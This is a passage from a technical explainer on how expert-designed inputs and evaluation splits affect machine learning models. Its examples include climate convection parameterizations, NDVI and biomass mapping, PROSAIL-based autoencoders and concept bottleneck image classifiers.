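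A neural network can instead learn this step from a simulation detailed enough to contain storms. The network's inputs describe one column, including the temperature and humidity at each level, and often sunlight and the heat rising from the surface. It outputs the rates of heating and moistening at each level. Some researchers average a detailed simulation over large grid boxes to get training data. Others use superparameterization, in which every column of a climate model contains its own small cloud model, and train the network to reproduce the small models' output. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) used this second method, and its network ran stably in a climate model for several simulated years.

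An offline test gives the network correct inputs and scores its outputs for a single time step. In a coupled test, the network runs inside the climate model, so its outputs change the temperature and humidity it receives at the next step. *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024) points out that a good offline score doesn't guarantee a good coupled simulation.

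### Why raw humidity leaves the training range

Climate models usually store specific humidity q, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Its upper limit, the saturation humidity, grows with temperature. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation gives the fractional growth per degree as L / (R × T²). Here L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (about 2.5 million joules), R is the gas constant for water vapour (461 joules per kilogram per degree) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 280 K, or 7 °C, this is 0.069, or about 7%. Four degrees of warming therefore raise the limit by about 31%, since 1.07⁴ = 1.31, and eight degrees raise it by about 72%.

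Suppose the warmest air in the training data can hold 20 grams of vapour per kilogram and holds 16 grams, or 80% of the limit. After four degrees of warming, the limit is 26.2 grams, and air at 80% of it holds 21 grams. The training data contains no value that high, so training doesn't determine what the network will predict for it. The relative humidity is still 80%, well within the training range.

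Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021; journal version 2024), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced three inputs with quantities whose distributions change little as the climate warms:

- Specific humidity became relative humidity, (R / R_d) × p × q / e_sat(T). Here p is the air pressure, R_d is the gas constant for dry air and e_sat is the vapour pressure at saturation.
- Temperature became buoyancy, g × (h_parcel − h_sat) / (κ × c_p × T). This estimates how strongly air lifted from near the surface would accelerate upwards at each level. The energy of the lifted air, h_parcel, is L × q + c_p × T near the surface, where c_p is the heat capacity of air. The energy of saturated air at the level itself, h_sat, is L × q_sat + c_p × T + g × z, where q_sat is the saturation humidity, g is gravity and z is the height. The factor κ allows for the part of the surplus energy that goes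 into vapour instead of warmth.
- Latent heat flux, the energy that evaporating water carries up from the surface, became that flux divided by L × (q_sat − q) near the surface. What remains depends mostly on wind speed and air density.

These formulas have no trainable parameters and use only inputs that the original network already had. With them, the network does not have to learn how saturation depends on temperature.

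Some equally sensible quantities did not work. The saturation deficit, q_sat − q, is a standard measure of how dry the air is, but in the example above it grows from 4 to 5.2 grams, again 31%. Subtracting the surface temperature from the temperature at each level fails high up, where the air warms much less than the surface. For the heat flux, dividing by q matched the distributions across climates slightly better than dividing by the deficit, but the resulting networks generalised less well. Researchers therefore have to test each candidate on predictions, even when its distribution looks stable.

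### From a cold planet to a warm one

Beucler and colleagues trained networks on a simulated ocean planet whose surface was 4 °C colder than a reference climate, and tested them with the surface 4 °C warmer than the reference. They compared candidate formulas only on the step from the cold climate to the reference, so the warm-climate results did not influence the choice. They also tested the networks on a cold planet with continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴ for models trained on the cold ocean planet.

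| Model and inputs | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

In the familiar climate, the new inputs made almost no difference, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to prefer them. In the warm climate, the network with the original inputs did much worse than linear regression. The new inputs reduced its error there by 81%, to 422. A network with the original inputs that trained directly on the warm climate did only slightly better, with an error of 362.

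Most of the gain came from changing the humidity input. In the tropics, that change alone reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 10. When Beucler and colleagues first tried the temperature formula without changing the humidity input, it seemed to make predictions worse. Its benefit appeared only after they had made both changes.

The results for continents were mixed. The new inputs helped a network trained on the ocean planet, but linear regression still did better in that test. For a network trained on the cold planet with continents, the new inputs raised the error on the ocean planet from 247 to 312. The formulas correct for changes in temperature but were not designed for a change in geography. The heat-flux formula also works less well over land. Adding two general-purpose techniques, dropout and batch normalization, lowered the errors of the networks with the new inputs to 224 on the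 continents and 229 on the ocean planet.

The study did not include a control that rescaled humidity in a physically meaningless way. Such a control could divide specific humidity by an arbitrary function that also grows by 7% per degree but has no meaning for clouds. If this worked as well as relative humidity, the gain would come from keeping the input within range, not from the link between relative humidity and cloud formation.

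### Upper-air humidity that storms put there

In the example of blood-pressure drugs, an input followed from the outcome it was supposed to predict. *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining* (Brenowitz and Bretherton, 2019) describes a similar case. Brenowitz and Bretherton averaged 80 days of a detailed simulation of an ocean planet over boxes 160 km wide and trained a network on the temperature and humidity at every vertical level.

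A similar network they had tested in 2018 was stable and highly accurate in a single column whose surroundings followed the recorded simulation. But when they connected the new network to a full atmosphere, whose winds could respond to it, huge storms formed in single grid boxes, and the simulation crashed after six days.

To find the cause, Brenowitz and Bretherton calculated how much a small change in each input changed each output. An extra gram of vapour per kilogram at a height of about 12 km made the network predict more than 10 grams per kilogram per day of drying at every level below. This makes no physical sense, because convection starts low and grows upwards. In an earlier study that made small changes to a detailed cloud model, the heating at each level depended mainly on the air beneath it.

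The network had learned a real correlation. Storms carry water to that height, where it lasts only about three hours, so moist air there almost always means that a storm is under way below. An offline test rewards a network for using this clue. In a coupled run the same clue creates a loop:

1. By chance, the upper air becomes slightly too moist.
2. The network predicts more rain and more heating.
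3. The heated air rises and carries more moisture upwards.
4. The network receives a still higher humidity and predicts even more rain.

Suppose each pass through the loop multiplies the extra moisture by 1.2. After 20 passes, there is about 38 times as much of it. If the factor were 0.8, the extra moisture would shrink to about 1% of its original amount. An offline test can't distinguish these cases because it starts every step from the correct humidity.

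Upper-air humidity is available at every step of a coupled run, unlike the drug record of an undiagnosed patient, but the network's own predictions help determine it. Its name and measured value are both correct, so someone checking the list of inputs would have to ask what causes each variable to change.

### Removing the upper-air inputs

Brenowitz and Bretherton retrained the network without the misleading inputs, which were humidity above about 7 km and temperature above about 11 km. The new network's drying and moistening were about a tenth as sensitive to its inputs, and simulations ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Its short forecasts had about half the error of a coarse model with no scheme for small-scale convection, a weak baseline. The average climate still drifted over longer periods. The circulation that carries air between the tropics and higher latitudes weakened by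 half, and tropical rainfall minus evaporation fell 40% below its value in the detailed simulation.

In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to predict such crashes without running the full model. They combined the network's response to small changes with simple equations for atmospheric waves, then calculated which waves would grow. When the network used all its inputs, one wave travelled at 44 metres per second and grew exponentially at a rate of 1.29 per day, which would make it about 2,300 times as large in six days if nothing limited it.

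They then set the network's responses to upper-air inputs to zero. Removing only temperature left growing waves with speeds of up to 50 metres per second, the same as with all the inputs. Removing only humidity left some growing waves at 100 metres per second. Removing both left only waves that stood still or moved at up to 1 metre per second, and these do not seem to cause crashes. This suggests that both inputs had to be removed, although only two of the four versions had been through a coupled test, and they did not retrain the network after each removal for the wave calculation.

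The remedy did not work for a network trained on superparameterized simulations. Brenowitz and colleagues removed the upper half of its temperature and humidity inputs, and it still crashed after about three days. They suspect the cause was an imperfect fit to the training data. Averaging the network's predictions over 128 randomly disturbed copies of the inputs delayed the crash, but only when the disturbances were large. With a spread of 15% or less, no run lasted more than 21 days. They do not recommend this method as a general solution because such large disturbances push the inputs outside the training range.

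The transformed inputs of Beucler and colleagues may also reduce confusion between cause and effect. The researchers compared their networks using SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs. In the network with original inputs, moisture at high levels seemed to influence the air far below. With relative humidity and buoyancy as inputs, heating at each level depended mostly on nearby levels. But the researchers tested the networks offline, so the results do not show whether the new inputs would have prevented a crash.

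### Relative humidity in a coupled model

In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks with each of four sets of inputs. They then coupled the networks to a simulation of an ocean planet 4 °C warmer than the one used for training. The table shows how many runs lasted a full year.

| Inputs | Runs that completed the year |
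|---|---|
| Specific humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, with north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity, with the previous step's heating and moistening | 14% |

Using relative humidity as an input nearly tripled the share of runs that survived, but 87% still failed. Runs could also survive without being accurate, and humidity errors were almost always larger in the warm climate than in the original one. Lin and colleagues conclude that such input choices help but cannot replace training on several climates. They changed only the humidity input and did not test buoyancy or the rescaled heat flux.

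The offline scores again gave a misleading ranking. Adding wind, ozone and the sun's angle increased the offline error in the warm climate, but simulations using networks with these inputs were the ones that most often ran without crashing.

### ClimSim and larger networks

Until recently, few groups could run coupled tests, and they used different models. *ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provided a large public dataset from a superparameterized climate model and software for running a trained network inside that model. The smaller version with real geography has only 384 columns for the whole globe but about 100 million examples.

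With this version, Hu and colleagues achieved a stable five-year simulation with continents, seasons and explicit clouds. They attribute the stability to a more capable network and an expert rule about cloud water. The network predicts total cloud water, and the rule divides it into liquid and ice according to the temperature T. The water is all ice below 253.16 K and all liquid above 273.16 K. In between, the liquid share rises linearly as (T − 253.16) / 20.

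The small cloud models that produced the training data use exactly this rule, so it was bound to suit them. The rule is only approximate for a whole column, which averages over warmer and colder air, but using it still greatly reduced errors in the coupled simulation. This is evidence that expert structure can help a large network reproduce a simulator, but not that real clouds follow the rule.

ClimSim was also used in a public competition with about 700 teams, judged only on offline accuracy. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) then ran coupled tests of six designs, five based on the winning entries and one the earlier U-Net. They trained each design under five set-ups and from three random starting points, for a total of 90 networks. Once every design had the same inputs and training, the winners' large offline lead over the U-Net nearly disappeared. The designs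 also had very similar errors, which suggests that much of the remaining error does not come from the choice of network.

With the standard inputs, all the designs but one ran for five years without drifting. Lin and colleagues then added the large-scale changes in temperature, water and wind, the network's target outputs from the previous two time steps, and latitude. Offline accuracy improved for every design, but the coupled results diverged:

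| Design | Coupled runs, standard inputs | Coupled runs, added inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezeformer (first place) | Stable | Crashed within ten simulated days |
| Pao Model (third place) | Stable | One run in three finished |
| Two LSTM designs (second and fifth place) | Stable | Temperature errors varied more between runs |
| ConvNeXt (fourth place) | Large temperature errors | Lowest temperature errors of any design |
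| U-Net | Stable | Stable |

The Squeezeformer had the best offline scores but crashed soonest in coupled runs. One possible reason is that the earlier outputs it receives as inputs are correct during training, but in a coupled run they are the network's own predictions, and their errors can feed back. Latitude could also act as a label for a climate zone, much as coordinates can identify a region in river models. Lin and colleagues added all these inputs at once, so their tests cannot separate the inputs' effects.

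Random starting points also affected stability. In two of the other set-ups, one of the three runs of the same design crashed in its fourth or fifth year, while the other two finished. A single stable simulation is therefore weak evidence that a set of inputs is safe.

We don't yet know whether relative humidity still helps at this scale, because all 90 networks used it and all the coupled runs had present-day sea temperatures. The best evidence that it remains useful with more data comes from offline tests. Beucler and colleagues trained networks on both the cold and the warm ocean planet, and those with all three transformed inputs still did better in about 95% of cases. The advantage was clearest when data was plentiful. Training on several climates therefore reduces the need to extrapolate, but the expert inputs still help. *CERA* (2025), which proposes another framework for predicting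 changed climates, also describes such transformations as promising.

Nearly all these tests measure agreement with another simulation. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026), however, put a network for deep convection into a widely used climate model and compared the results with observed rainfall from 2001 to 2014, including the time of day when rain peaks. It used a network design that had performed well both offline and in the coupled model.

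## Satellite maps of vegetation and forest

Makers of satellite maps use a fixed formula, the vegetation index, to turn reflected light into an indicator of plant growth, much as climate modellers used relative humidity. They also give their models expert maps of climate, terrain and soil, and some build in a physical model of how leaves scatter light. An index can reveal the answers a model is tested on, and the expert maps can reveal a pixel's location. A fixed physical model leaves less room for hidden information, but it can't always determine which leaf properties produced the reflected light.

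### Labels made from the inputs

Leaves absorb red light for photosynthesis and reflect much of the near-infrared light (NIR) that reaches them. The normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) expresses this contrast as a number between −1 and 1:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

A pixel that reflects 0.5 of the near-infrared light and 0.1 of the red has an NDVI of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Bare soil that reflects 0.30 of the near-infrared and 0.25 of the red has an NDVI of 0.09.

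Suppose a mapmaker labels every pixel with an NDVI above 0.4 as vegetated, then trains a network to predict those labels from the two bands used to compute NDVI, red and near-infrared (NIR). The rule NDVI > 0.4 rearranges to 0.6 × NIR > 1.4 × red, or NIR > 2.33 × red, so the sign of a single weighted sum of the two inputs reproduces the labels exactly. Because the rule is the same everywhere, the network can score almost perfectly in any place and any year, but its score doesn't show whether plants grow there. This is target leakage, and keeping the training and test pixels apart doesn't remove it.

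Leaving NDVI out of the inputs doesn't help either. According to *WeedMap* (2018), a paper on finding weeds in aerial images, a network given the red and near-infrared bands should do about as well as one given only NDVI, because it can learn the relationship between the bands itself.

Nazhifah, Maulyanda and colleagues (2025) reported a test of this kind for the Indonesian city of Banda Aceh in *Comparative Evaluation of NDVI-Based Vegetation Classification Using Rule-Based Approach and Random Forest*. They labelled a pixel as vegetation if its NDVI in Sentinel-2 satellite images was above 0.3. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the same Sentinel-2 NDVI and the NDVI from another satellite, Landsat 8. They compared it with a simple rule that called a pixel vegetation if its Sentinel-2 NDVI was above 0.45.

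| Method | Non-vegetation pixels right | Vegetation pixels right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 135 of 135 | 161 of 161 | 100% |
| NDVI above 0.45 | 135 of 135 | 101 of 161 | 79.7% |

Nazhifah and colleagues suspect that some pixels were in both the training and test data, but the random forest could score just as well without any overlap, since one split at an NDVI of 0.3 reproduces the labels. The simple rule's errors also follow from the definitions. All 60 pixels it missed must have an NDVI between 0.3 and 0.45, and it could not mistake non-vegetation for vegetation, because every pixel labelled non-vegetation was at 0.3 or below. The 20-point gap therefore reflects the difference between the two thresholds and doesn't support the article's conclusion that machine learning finds vegetation more reliably. The article also lists accuracies of 0.89 and 0.76 for the two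 methods, which don't match its own counts. Nazhifah and colleagues recommend checking against field surveys or sharper images, which would solve the problem if the labels came from those sources.

Labels like these can also distort comparisons between types of model. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset of water-quality measurements, documents this in its first release, where the label was a threshold rule on eight of the inputs. A decision tree given only those eight inputs recovered the label with 99.5% accuracy. Two larger tree-based models scored above 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each class equal weight. Logistic regression scored 0.80 because it can't represent sharp thresholds, so the ranking isn't evidence of which model best captures water quality.

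The problem is harder to notice when the labels come from another map. *Scalable Geospatial Data Generation Using AlphaEarth Foundations Model* (2025) treats a map of vegetation types as ground truth, although decision trees produced that map from field and satellite data. A model can then score higher by copying the map's errors than by correcting them. *AEF-Econ* (2026) tests its satellite embeddings partly on NDVI from Landsat 8, which also supplied one stream of its training data. A high score on that test would show that the embeddings preserve NDVI, but not that they describe vegetation on the ground.

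Errors in such maps can be mistaken for ecological findings. Ecologists found that satellite estimates of tree cover cluster around certain values, and took this as evidence that forest and savanna are alternative stable states of the same land. In 2014 Hanan and colleagues argued that the decision trees used to produce the estimates could bias this pattern. Staver and Hansen (2015), in *Analysis of stable states in global savannas*, replied that this account of the flaws was compelling but overlooked important aspects of how the dataset uses decision trees.

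### Climate and terrain layers that reveal location

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, investigated why two widely used maps of tropical forest biomass showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though both had good reported accuracy. Aboveground biomass, the weight of living trees above the soil, determines how much carbon a forest stores.

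Ploton and colleagues used field measurements of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to calculate biomass in squares one kilometre wide. After they removed unsuitable squares, 28,225 remained. They trained a random forest with 36 inputs: 22 measures of climate, 4 of terrain, 1 of soil type, and 9 of reflected light from MODIS, a satellite instrument. Experts could give a reason for including each input.

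They first tested the model the usual way, holding out a random tenth of the squares at a time. They then grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held out whole clusters. In the table, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass.

| Test | R² | Root-mean-square error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random squares held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
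| Always predicting the mean | – | 82 |

Nearby forests are alike, and in these data biomass stayed correlated over distances of up to about 120 km. A randomly chosen test square usually had training squares close by, so a model could do well by identifying the area and predicting the biomass of those nearby squares. When Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within 50 km of each test square, R² fell to about 0.15. When they removed those within more than 100 km, it was practically zero.

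They then trained a model on only geographic coordinates, and it did about as well at every distance as the model with 36 expert inputs. They also predicted each square's coordinates from the expert inputs, with a typical error of about 25 km, which is precise enough to find squares with similar biomass. Each layer accurately describes rainfall, slope or reflected light, but together the layers identify a square's approximate location.

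As with random vectors for catchments, equal scores don't prove that the two models work in the same way. Identity leakage is the more likely explanation, because accuracy fell at a distance and because MODIS becomes uninformative above roughly 100 tonnes of biomass per hectare, while these forests averaged 296. Modellers often check whether a model's errors form patterns on the map, but this didn't reveal the problem in the random test, because the model had already fitted the spatial pattern and left none in the errors.

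The same thing may have happened with a global map of nematode worms, which used 73 inputs and had a reported R² of 0.86. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 with coordinates alone. They warned against using such a model to explain what determines where the worms live.

### The dispute over spatial splits

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that tests on distant squares do not measure the accuracy of the whole map. A map's accuracy is its average error over all its cells, many of which may lie close to a measurement, and a test that uses only distant cells leaves out these easier ones. Holding out a whole region can also remove its climate from the training data, so the model is tested on conditions it was not trained on. Ploton and colleagues had included a safeguard against this in their tests with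 removed neighbours.

To measure the effect, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so that they could calculate the real error of any new map. They drew 500 locations, trained a random forest with 28 inputs, and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling layouts. Random splits estimated the error almost correctly when the locations were spread across the area, but underestimated it when the locations were clustered. Spatial splits overestimated the error in every layout. A separate random sample of the whole area gave unbiased estimates, and Wadoux and colleagues recommend this method.

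The layout changes the answer. Suppose a model's root-mean-square error is 50 tonnes per hectare near field plots and 80 far from them.

| Field plots | Share of map near a plot | True map error | Random split | Test only on distant places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across the map | 90% | 54 | 54 | 80 |
| In a few dense clusters | 10% | 78 | 50 | 80 |

A random split estimates the map's accuracy correctly when plots are scattered, but it is far too optimistic when they are clustered, because every test plot then has training plots close by and most of the map does not. The central African plots lay in dense clusters in logging concessions, with large unsampled areas between them. Based on Wadoux and colleagues' results, a random split would be too optimistic there.

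Spatial splits can also be too lenient. The supplement to *Data leakage jeopardizes ecological applications of machine learning* (2023) reports tests on 2,000 artificial datasets that imitate satellite studies of marine life. Simple linear models had the lowest true error on most of them, but random splits made random forests look best. Holding out spatial blocks reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

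Neither kind of split measures what the expert layers contribute. A map can be accurate because its model interpolates well between plots, and that may be enough for a user who only wants the map. But someone who uses the model as evidence that rainfall controls biomass, or to predict the effect of a changed climate, needs the layers to predict biomass for the reasons their names suggest. The comparison with coordinates is more informative for those uses. Wadoux and colleagues note that Ploton and colleagues did not measure how strongly biomass depends on each input, and that researchers have not defined what it means to validate a model rather than a map.

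Recent studies still differ in how they separate training and test data. *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting* (2025) warns that taking training and test pixels from the same field plot makes results too optimistic, and tests geographic blocks of several sizes. The F1 score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.82 with the smallest blocks to 0.63 with the largest. The paper attributes the drop to having less training data, and adopts blocks 60 metres wide. But larger blocks also put training and test pixels farther apart, and the scores alone can't show which cause contributed more to the drop.

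*Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses tiles 0.1 degrees wide, or about 11 km at the equator. That is much less than the 120 km over which biomass was correlated in central Africa. But the method is meant to fill gaps between satellite measurements, so it will normally have measurements nearby when it is used.

Some studies now include a model based on location alone. *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026), which maps the hazard from metals leaching out of coal-ash sites, held out spatial blocks for testing and included a model whose only input was distance to the ash. Retraining the main model without vegetation indices did not reduce its performance. At one site, however, a model with only vegetation inputs was 89% accurate, compared with 74% for always predicting the more common class.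 The indices contained relevant information but added little to the environmental maps.

For embeddings such as AlphaEarth, *Earth Embeddings* (2026) describes an audit that found that the accuracy of identical models on the same benchmark differed by more than ten points. The paper calls for shared tests that cover new regions and time periods, because researchers still use different labels and spatial splits.

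### A fixed model of light scattering

A network that receives an index or a climate layer as input can use it in any way. Yoël Zérah, Silvia Valero and Jordi Inglada instead placed the expert content after the network, where every estimate has to pass through it. *Physics informed Transformer-VAE for biophysical parameter estimation* (Mensah, Aderinto and colleagues, 2025) describes that 2024 design and presents a variant of it.

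Both use PROSAIL, an established model that calculates how much light a plant canopy reflects. One part of PROSAIL computes the light that a single leaf reflects and transmits, and the other combines many leaves with the soil below. Mapmakers need the reverse calculation, from light to leaves. The network learns it as follows:

1. An encoder receives one pixel's reflectance in 10 Sentinel-2 bands, along with three angles that describe the positions of the sun and satellite.
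2. It outputs a mean and a spread for each of 11 properties, all within physical limits. They include chlorophyll, leaf water, leaf angle, soil brightness and leaf area index, the area of leaves per unit of ground.
3. The program draws a value for each property and passes the values to PROSAIL.
4. PROSAIL calculates the light that such a canopy would reflect in the 10 bands.
5. Training compares the result with the original reflectance and adjusts the encoder. PROSAIL has no trainable weights.

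This arrangement is an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. In an ordinary autoencoder, the part that rebuilds the input, called the decoder, is also a neural network. The two parts learn together, so they can settle on any code that works, whatever names people give the numbers. The final stage in the coin example learned such a code when it learned to treat 0.9 and 0.7 differently. Here the decoder is PROSAIL, which can't learn a code. If the encoder stored a soil type in the decimals of the chlorophyll value, PROSAIL would simply compute the light for slightly more or less chlorophyll.

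The values can still be distorted by effects that PROSAIL omits. Suppose thin haze remains in an image and brightens the red band. PROSAIL has no setting for haze, so the closest match may be a canopy with less chlorophyll, which absorbs less red light. The chlorophyll value would then partly describe the haze, much as an evaporation value can compensate for rain that the gauges missed. The fixed equations prevent an arbitrary code but not this compensation. A close match to the image does not rule it out either, because the encoder can adjust 11 properties to fit only 10 bands.

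Mensah and colleagues trained their version on 500,000 spectra simulated by PROSAIL, while Zérah and colleagues used real images. PROSAIL can account for everything in the simulated spectra except a little added noise, so training doesn't reward the encoder for compensating for effects that PROSAIL leaves out. Real images can still contain such effects.

### Several canopies behind one spectrum

Even if PROSAIL were perfect, different canopies could look almost the same from above. In a simple approximation, the share of ground visible from directly overhead is

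exp(−leaf area index × cos(leaf angle))

where the angle is measured from the horizontal. A leaf area index of 2 with leaves at 30° leaves 18% of the ground visible. So does an index of 3 with leaves at 55°, because steeper leaves cover less ground. The full spectra would differ somewhat, but changes in chlorophyll, soil brightness and other properties can offset much of the difference, and noise can hide the rest.

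The loss used in training has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + β × distance from the prior

Here the prior, or starting assumption about the properties, gives every value within a property's range the same probability, and β sets how strongly training pushes the encoder toward this prior. If two canopies fit a spectrum equally well, neither the fit nor the prior strongly favors the correct one.

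Mensah and colleagues tried to help the encoder by making their simulations realistic. For example, when leaf area was near its maximum, they allowed only chlorophyll values from 45 to 90 micrograms per square centimetre, instead of 20 to 90. But the encoder receives only the simulated spectrum, not the true properties behind it. The restriction therefore affects which spectra the encoder trains on, but does little to help it identify which of two canopies with matching spectra is the right one.

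The encoder reports a separate spread for each property, so users can see from this ambiguity that leaf area and leaf angle are both uncertain, but not that a larger leaf area requires a steeper angle. This matters when a person corrects a value. If the model has estimated a leaf area index of 2 and a leaf angle of 30°, and a field measurement shows that the index is 3, changing only the index reduces the visible ground from 18% to 7%. The corrected canopy no longer matches the image, although the person entered the right number. To use the correction, the program would have to hold the index at 3 and estimate the other properties again.

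Mensah and colleagues checked the encoder against field measurements, which are independent of the model. The measurements came from crops at Barrax in Spain, a deciduous forest at Wytham Woods in England, and the BelSAR dataset. At Barrax and Wytham, field teams had estimated leaf area with optical instruments and photographs taken through the canopy, and at Wytham also from fallen leaves. They had measured chlorophyll in leaf samples or with handheld meters. The researchers applied the encoder, without retraining it, to satellite images from around the same dates. They excluded some unsuitable points, such as an alfalfa field that a farmer had cut between the measurement and the satellite's pass.

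They report accuracy comparable to that of models trained on real images, for leaf area and for canopy chlorophyll, which is leaf area multiplied by the chlorophyll per unit of leaf. Checking both is useful because a model could get the product right and both factors wrong. For example, a leaf area index of 2 with 60 micrograms of chlorophyll per square centimetre of leaf gives the same canopy chlorophyll as an index of 3 with 40. The tests don't cover the other properties, such as leaf angle and soil brightness, so there is less evidence that those outputs match their names, even though they come from the same network and equations.

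### A trainable part beside the physics

Errors in fixed equations can distort the named values, and one remedy is to let a network correct the equations. *From Spectra to Biophysical Insights* (2024) does this with an autoencoder that inverts a physical model of light and learns to correct its biases. The correction can make the named values more likely to be right, but it also reopens the route for leakage that a fixed decoder closes.

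Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, explain the risk with a swinging pendulum. Its motion follows

acceleration + ω² × sin(angle) + friction × speed − outside force = 0

The modeller knows the first two terms, and a neural network must learn the rest. The encoder estimates ω, which sets how fast the pendulum swings. If the true ω is 2, the second term is 4 × sin(angle). If the encoder estimates 1 instead, the equation supplies only 1 × sin(angle), but a flexible network can add the missing 3 × sin(angle) along with the friction and outside force. The predicted motion is then perfect even though the estimated ω is wrong. Training for accuracy alone does not favour ω = 2 over ω = 1, and the model may not use the physics at all.

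Takeishi and Kalousis address this by training the model with a penalty on the difference between its predictions and those of a version that contains only the physics. In the pendulum example, that version sets the network's contribution to zero. With ω = 2, the network has to supply only the friction and outside force, so the difference is usually smaller than with ω = 1. They also train the encoder to remove the effects modelled by the network before estimating ω. They report that their models extrapolated better and that changing the physical values altered the output in meaningful ways.

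The modeller still has to choose the weight of the penalty. If it is too low, the network can replace the equations. If it is very high, the network contributes almost nothing, and the model behaves like one with a fixed decoder. The estimate of ω may then shift to compensate for friction that the known equation leaves out.

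## Image classifiers with named concepts: how extra information gets in

Like the satellite model, a concept bottleneck model passes everything through named values. One network turns an image into concept values, and a second, the label predictor, turns those values into an answer. Because both networks can learn, the values can come to carry meanings that their names don't describe. The satellite model's network could not encode extra information in its chlorophyll value this way, because PROSAIL's equations were fixed and could not learn to decode it.

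### Three ways to train the same model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that ordinary neural networks had overtaken in accuracy. They tested it on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They also tested it on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

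The first network, g, computes the concept values ĉ = g(x) from an image x. The label predictor, f, then computes the answer f(ĉ). Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the true concepts from images, and f to predict the label from the true concepts. Only when the model is in use does f receive the values that g predicts.
- Sequential training teaches g in the same way, then trains f on the values that g predicts.
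- Joint training adjusts both networks at once to reduce a single loss, label error + λ × (sum of the errors on all concepts).

The table gives their results on test images. The knee error is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Species wrong | Attributes wrong | Knee error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
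| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

On birds, joint training made the fewest errors of the three in both species and attributes, so neither score was a reason to distrust it. But λ was only 0.01. The leak in the coin example raised the concept error by 0.33 bits, so the same distortion of one bird attribute would add just 0.0033 bits to the weighted concept loss. That distortion would lower the total loss if it made the species even slightly easier to predict. Koh and colleagues presented this freedom as an advantage because it lets the model refine its version of the concepts to improve its predictions.

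### One concept that did the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested how narrow the bottleneck was. They trained knee models with each of the ten concepts on its own. For comparison, they gave a label predictor that concept's true value.

| Model | Knee error, one concept | Knee error, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
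| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as a model with all ten, and much better than is possible from the true value of that concept alone. The model's value for that concept must have carried other information about the knee. This happened even though λ was 1, a hundred times the value used for birds.

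Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. They saw no reason for a sequential model to store label information in its concept values, because g learns the concepts before any label can influence it. But some may have got in anyway. In their results, the sequential model's error for each of the ten concepts was no higher than the error with the true value, and up to 0.09 lower.

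Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs, even after independent training. They acknowledge that saliency methods may not be suitable for this task.

Another explanation is the way the birds were labelled. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", even if its wings were out of sight. For those photographs, a network can predict the attribute only by recognising the bird from its other features. Training on these labels therefore encourages the network to identify the species first and infer the attributes from it, much as river models could use catchment attributes to recognise a catchment.

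### Graded scores describe more than the concept

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that information also leaks under sequential training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer to both was always no. A label predictor then used the network's two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, whereas the true concept values would have allowed only guessing, at 50%.

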